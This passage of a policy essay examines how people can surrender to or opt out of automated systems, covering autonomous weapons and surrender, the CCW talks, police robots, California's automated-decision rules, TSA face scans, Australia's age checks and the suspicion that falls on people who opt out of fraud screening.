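A machine that tried to tell genuine surrenders from feigned ones would probably do badly. Suppose 200 soldiers raise their hands to a drone, and 10 of them are feigning. The drone notices every raised hand, and its software catches 6 of the 10 feigned surrenders but wrongly rejects 19 of the 190 genuine ones.

| | Drone spares everyone with raised hands | Drone attacks those it judges to be feigning |
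|---|---|---|
| Genuine surrenders attacked | 0 | 19 |
| Feigned surrenders spared | 10 | 4 |

Of the 25 people the second drone attacks, 19 have genuinely surrendered. Even if one ignored the law and counted only lives, the attacks would save lives overall only if the six feigners would otherwise have killed more than three people each, on average. If half of the 200 were feigning, the same software would attack 60 feigners and 10 people who had genuinely surrendered, so an army that meets constant deception has a much stronger reason for suspicion.

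The danger of sparing someone who fakes surrender also depends on who is within his reach. A suicide bomber who walks up to a drone destroys only a machine, so the drone can wait where an infantryman can't. It can lead the person away from his weapons and make him open his coat before any soldier comes near. In Mosul, Iraqi forces told fighters to come forward in small groups, and their refusal helped show that the surrender was false.

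Waiting does not deal with soldiers who raise their hands whenever a drone arrives and start shooting again once it leaves. As with appeals, a signal with no downside for the sender invites abuse. Sparrow thinks such tactics would easily fool a machine that can't recognise perfidy. Recording each encounter would help people identify and prosecute offenders later. Someone who resumes firing also loses protection at once, so the drone's side may attack him again. Some losses would remain, but an army that responded by ignoring raised hands would give its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

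### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. The December 2025 draft from its expert group, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers lethal systems that identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It would ban systems that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also calls for realistic testing and a way to deactivate the weapons in time.

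The draft does not mention surrender. It requires compliance with existing law, so Article 41 would still apply, but an army could meet the draft's testing requirement without checking how its weapon responds to raised hands.

The ICRC wants to avoid the problem by keeping autonomous weapons away from people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wants to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An earlier draft contained this restriction, but the July 2026 version dropped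 it.

A ban would protect surrendering infantry better than any recogniser now available, and it would still allow remotely operated drones like Ukraine's. Recognising surrender would still matter, because an autonomous weapon could attack a tank after its crew had climbed out with their hands up. Wood's headquarters example is the best argument against a ban, because a commander who couldn't use the drone might use the bomb instead. The commander could still send a drone with a human operator, unless jamming or thick walls cut the link, but those are the conditions in which armies most want autonomy.

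The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will draw up an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on negotiations.

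For soldiers trying to surrender, the wording drafted over the next two years may matter as much as whether the instrument is legally binding. Even a voluntary text could call for armies to test whether their weapons recognize surrender and to publish the results. A binding treaty that repeated the December draft would add little to what Article 41 already requires.

### Armed police robots

The ICRC also fears that weapons designed to target people will spread from war to policing. In war, an enemy soldier is a lawful target until he surrenders or is otherwise out of the fight. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, so a suspect is protected unless the threat he poses justifies shooting him. A police robot that held fire only after recognising a surrender would wrongly apply the wartime rule to suspects.

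Under the United Nations' 1990 principles on police use of firearms, officers should identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to respond, unless this would be dangerous or pointless. The principles don't mention robots, but police would find them hard to follow if they used a robot that couldn't give a warning or notice the person's response.

Specific rules on armed police robots and drones are patchy. In 2016, after hours of failed negotiation, Dallas police used a remotely operated robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots for deadly force in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. A 2021 California law requires local elected bodies to approve police policies on military equipment, including unmanned vehicles.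 North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but not less lethal ones such as tasers.

Unless a suspect is threatening someone else, a remotely operated robot can give them more time to surrender than an officer can, because nobody's life depends on how quickly it fires. It can carry a loudspeaker, a microphone and a phone. Police already send unarmed robots to deliver phones to people who have barricaded themselves in, who can then arrange with a negotiator how to come out.

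## When can a person opt out, and what does refusing cost?

Opting out works best before a system has done anything, whereas a soldier can surrender to a drone only after it has found him. People who opt out usually lose time, convenience or the service itself, and how much they lose depends on what they refuse.

### Three things a person can refuse

A person may refuse to let a system process her, which usually means going without whatever the system controls. She may want an employee of the business, rather than software, to make the decision about her. Or she may let the software decide but withhold one input, such as a scan of her face or a record of what she has watched.

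| What she refuses | What still happens | Example | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All processing | Nothing, as far as she is concerned | Staying off a platform | The service |
| Automation | An employee decides, often from the same records | Opting out of a landlord's screening software | Delay |
| One input | The software works with the rest | Declining a face scan at an airport | A slower check or a worse result |

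Withholding one input is a weaker refusal than the others because the automated system still handles the person. Most legal rights to opt out concern automation or a single input, so someone who objects to any processing often has to stay away.

### California: an opt-out or an appeal

California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, has written the most detailed rules on refusing automation. Its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

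The right to opt out applies when a business uses software to grant or deny someone financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare without human involvement. An employee's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules don't cover government agencies or many charities. They also exclude much of the customer data that banks hold, because a federal privacy law covers it.

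According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the CPPA narrowed the draft rules' definition after public comments to cover only decisions made without human involvement. It also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the draft to make the rules simpler for businesses.

A business must explain beforehand what the software will decide, how it works and what happens to people who opt out. It cannot require people to open an account or prove their identity to opt out. If someone opts out before the software starts processing their data, the business may not begin. If they opt out later, it has 15 business days to stop. It must also wait at least 12 months before asking them to change their mind.

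Under two of the three exceptions, a business need not offer an opt-out from software that assesses people's ability for hiring or admission, or from software that allocates work and pay, as long as the software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant cannot easily check either condition. Job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues clearly preferred hiring systems with an opt-out, but a Californian employer can often refuse to offer one.

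The remaining exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must consider whatever information the person sends, understand the software's output and have the authority to overturn the decision. The business has 45 days to answer and can extend that to 90.

This exception may look like a loophole, but many people would be better off with the appeal. Suppose a large landlord's software wrongly refuses 8% of good tenants, and an employee deciding alone would wrongly refuse 12%. A good tenant who opts out has a 12% chance of a wrongful refusal. If she can appeal instead, she lets the software decide and challenges it only if it refuses her. If the reviewer repeats half of the software's mistakes and wrongly rejects 12% of the other appeals, her chance of ending up wrongly refused is

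8% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 4.5%.

Appealing gives her two chances of approval, while opting out gives her only one. However, the rules do not require the landlord to hold the flat while she appeals. Opting out is also better for someone who knows the software will misjudge her, perhaps because she earns her income abroad.

A landlord that offers the opt-out does not also have to offer the appeal. If a tenant ignores the notice and the software wrongly refuses her, opting out later stops further processing but does not undo the refusal. She can still ask how the software reached its result and have wrong data corrected.

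The rules forbid businesses from retaliating against people who opt out, but they set no deadline for the employee's decision. A landlord could therefore disadvantage people who opt out simply by delaying. California's privacy law also allows some price differences that reflect the value of a person's data, so the ban on retaliation may not prevent every surcharge.

### China and the European Union

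Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse to let the organisation decide solely by automated means. This right depends on the person using it, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR works as a general ban. If the organisation rejects the request, the person can sue.

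Article 24 does not specify who must take over the decision, how quickly, or whether they must consider new evidence. Svetlichnaya (2025), in *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions*, concludes that China has no explicit mechanism for contesting AI decisions. That seems fair, since Article 24 lets a person refuse the automated method but gives them no procedure for showing that the result was wrong.

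China's rules are more specific about refusing the use of particular kinds of data. Article 24 also requires businesses that send automated recommendations or marketing to offer a version that ignores people's personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. Rules in force since March 2022 require recommendation services to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Rules on face recognition from June 2025 bar organisations from making a face scan the only way to verify someone if another method would work.

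The EU has a similar right for social media. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first of these had to comply from August 2023. Each of their recommendation systems must have at least one option that does not use profiling. Software still chooses what the user sees, but it might show the newest posts first, or videos that are popular locally.

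The law does not make the profiling-free feed the default, so how hard it is to stay on it depends on the platform's design. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram had been switching users back to the profiled feed after they chose the other one. The court ordered Meta to make the profiling-free option easy to find and to save users' choices.

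### Why so few people opt out

People rarely opt out when they have to look for the option. Johnson, Shriver and Du found in 2020 that only 0.23% of American advertising impressions went to people who had used the advertising industry's scheme for opting out of behavioural advertising. When Apple began making iPhone apps ask permission to track people in 2021, most people refused, by most industry estimates. The two schemes differ in other ways, but asking people directly makes a large difference.

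Low take-up is therefore poor evidence that people are content, though it may partly reflect what they would lose by opting out. For three months around the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed in chronological order. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Seeing more untrustworthy material is probably a loss, but spending less time on Facebook is not obviously one.

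### Face scans at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, uses cameras to compare travellers' faces with the photographs on their identity documents. Passengers may decline and have an officer make the comparison instead. Miller (2026) writes in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* that refusing will almost certainly have no major repercussions.

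Many passengers do not know that they can opt out. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analysed 420 survey responses about trips between March 2024 and June 2025. Only four people said that an officer had asked for their consent, and 55% had seen no sign about the right to opt out. Among the 411 who gave a clear answer, 237 had asked to opt out. Of these, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 were not sure.

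The other 174 had not asked to opt out. Of these, 83 did not know they could refuse, 48 said the camera had scanned them before they had a chance, and 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences. The remaining eight chose a plain "no" without a reason.

Officers set 27 people aside for extra manual screening after they refused the scan, and for one of them the delay contributed to a missed flight. Another 23 said officers had told them something false, such as that the scan was mandatory or that refusing would put them on a list. Of the 192 people who described how officers treated them, 130 reported negative treatment.

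These figures cannot show how many passengers refuse or how often officers treat them badly. The Algorithmic Justice League, which ran the survey, campaigns against harms from AI and wants the TSA to halt the scans. It recruited people through its website, social media and newsletters, and told them about their right to opt out, so its respondents were probably much more likely than other travellers to refuse. People with bad experiences also had more reason to reply.

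Official complaint counts, by contrast, may be too low, because the TSA's complaint system had no category for face recognition. Buolamwini and colleagues cite a government oversight board that found 97 complaints about the scans between May 2023 and February 2024, when the TSA was receiving about 2,000 reports a day on all subjects.

How much trouble refusing causes also seems to depend on the officer. In March 2025 one traveller at the Las Vegas airport asked to opt out, and the officer closed the lane, spent about ten minutes on the check and suggested allowing the photograph next time. Another traveller made the same request there that month, and the officer said it was fine. HuffPost's *Why You Can (And Should) Opt Out Of TSA Facial Recognition* reports that officers told Senator Jeff Merkley that refusing would cause a significant delay, but he refused and met no apparent delay.

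A passenger may have good reasons to refuse even an accurate scan. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) describes an audit that criticised how the TSA protects this data. A passenger who refuses may still be photographed, as ten respondents noticed that the cameras pointed towards the queue and could capture them in other passengers' pictures.

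The simplest improvement would be for officers to ask every passenger, "Camera or ID?" Refusing would then take no more courage than accepting, and officers would have less reason to treat refusals as a nuisance. A Senate bill would go further and make the ordinary ID check the default, but airlines opposed it, according to Biometric Update's *Airlines push back against Senate effort to limit TSA facial recognition*. Liang (2026) reports in *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* that the TSA is installing automated gates that use biometrics. These gates could make refusing harder if fewer staffed lanes remain beside them.

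### Is the human alternative any better?

A person is probably worse than software at checking faces. In a 2014 study by White and colleagues, Australian passport officers compared photographs with the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and they did no better than students. Software also makes mistakes, and its error rate varies between groups. According to the government figures in *Comply to Fly?*, the newest TSA algorithm wrongly failed to match West African travellers more often than any other group, but still only 0.21% of the time.

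The evidence on other kinds of judgement is similar but weaker. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those of a formula or statistical rule. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%.

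A typical person who opts out of a well-tested system should expect a slightly worse decision. But Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the human.

But the people who opt out are not always typical. Someone whose file lists another person's debts may get a much better result from an employee who can ask about those debts, though not from one who only reads the same file.

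### Age checks under Australia's social media ban

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. People who want an account cannot opt out of having their age assessed, but the law lets them withhold their official documents. A platform may ask for government identification, or use an accredited digital identity service, only if it also offers a reasonable alternative.

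Platforms often start by estimating age from data they already have, such as how long an account has existed and how its owner behaves, so most adults never face an explicit check. When a platform doubts someone's age, the alternatives to an identity document include a video selfie, which software uses to estimate age, and on Snapchat, a check through the person's bank. The law requires anyone who collects information for an age check to destroy it after using it for that purpose.

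By mid-January 2026 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to children under 16. That total doesn't show how many of the owners were actually 16 or older.

A user removed by mistake has to appeal to the platform. Meta, for example, lets people prove their age with a selfie or an identity document and then restores the account. The regulator, eSafety, asks platforms in its guidance to provide a fair and timely way to seek review. Unlike the EU, however, the law did not create an independent body to hear disputes.

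Sixteen-year-olds are in the worst position. Software estimates age least reliably for people close to the limit, so a selfie may repeat the mistake that lost them the account. Many of them also have no driving licence. A passport or a bank check would settle the matter, so the alternatives may be least useful to those who most need to avoid showing official documents. Accepting a school record or a parent's confirmation would help them, though a determined 15-year-old could exploit the latter.

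The cost of refusing every check is losing the account. Some services, including YouTube, still let people watch without logging in.

### The guilty leave first

Fraud screening and policing rarely allow opt-outs because the guilty would use them first, and that also makes refusal look suspicious.

Suppose the invented bank, which screens a million payments of which 1,000 are fraudulent, lets customers opt out. Fraudsters opt out of screening for 90% of their payments, and honest customers for 1% of theirs. The unscreened group then contains 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones, so about 8% of it is fraudulent, compared with 0.1% of all payments. If *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *g* the share of those that opt out and *h* the share of honest payments that do, the share of fraud among the opt-outs is

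*pg* / [*pg* + (1 − *p*)*h*].

The bank would have good reason to look harder at that group. An honest customer who opted out for privacy would then face more questions than if she had accepted the software, and some customers like her would opt back in. As *h* falls, the remaining refusers look even more suspicious. In 2011 the legal scholar Scott Peppet called this process the unravelling of privacy, in which silence counts against people once most of those with nothing to hide have disclosed. The pedestrian in Romford who covered his face near police cameras had a similar problem.

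If honest customers opted out for 30% of their payments, only 0.3% of the unscreened payments would be fraudulent, so refusing would hardly look suspicious. But the bank would have to check more than 300,000 payments by hand. At five minutes each, that would take about 25,000 hours, compared with about 900 hours in the first case. An opt-out from fraud screening therefore either makes the customers who use it look suspicious or takes the bank many hours of work.

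### Replies to the argument

The argument is weaker where the alternative is as strict as the machine. Fraudsters gain nothing by opting out if an employee would catch them just as often. Airports don't quite meet this condition, because someone travelling on a lookalike's passport would rather face an officer who misses one impostor in seven. But officers still check the document and screen the bags of everyone who refuses, so a missed impostor is less dangerous than a missed weapon, and the TSA can accept the risk of letting people decline.

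A rule can also forbid drawing conclusions from a refusal. The US Supreme Court held in 1991 that refusing to cooperate with the police does not by itself justify detaining someone. Such rules help when an officer has to give a court reasons, but they can't stop the officer from paying closer attention to someone who refuses.

Offering an appeal instead of an opt-out avoids much of the problem, because a fraudster has to go through the screening before he can appeal against it. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, seems to have reached a similar view. Its draft rules had a separate exception from the opt-out for security, fraud prevention and safety, which it later deleted as unnecessary. According to its statement of reasons, this was partly because a business can offer a human appeal instead and can reject opt-out requests that it believes to be fraudulent.

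None of this helps people who object to the system itself, such as a protester who does not want the police to scan her face. For them, limits on where anyone may use a system work better than individual opt-outs. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in certain serious crimes listed in the Act. Even these uses are allowed only where national law permits them. Buolamwini and colleagues note that Maine, Boston and San Francisco have also restricted or banned the technology.

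A limit on the system's use protects people who never see the sign, and nobody has to attract attention by refusing. It also removes the system for everyone who would have accepted it, and the police lose whatever arrests it would have produced. Those losses matter a lot where the alerts are accurate and the suspects dangerous, and much less where a shop wants to recognise people who once stole something small.
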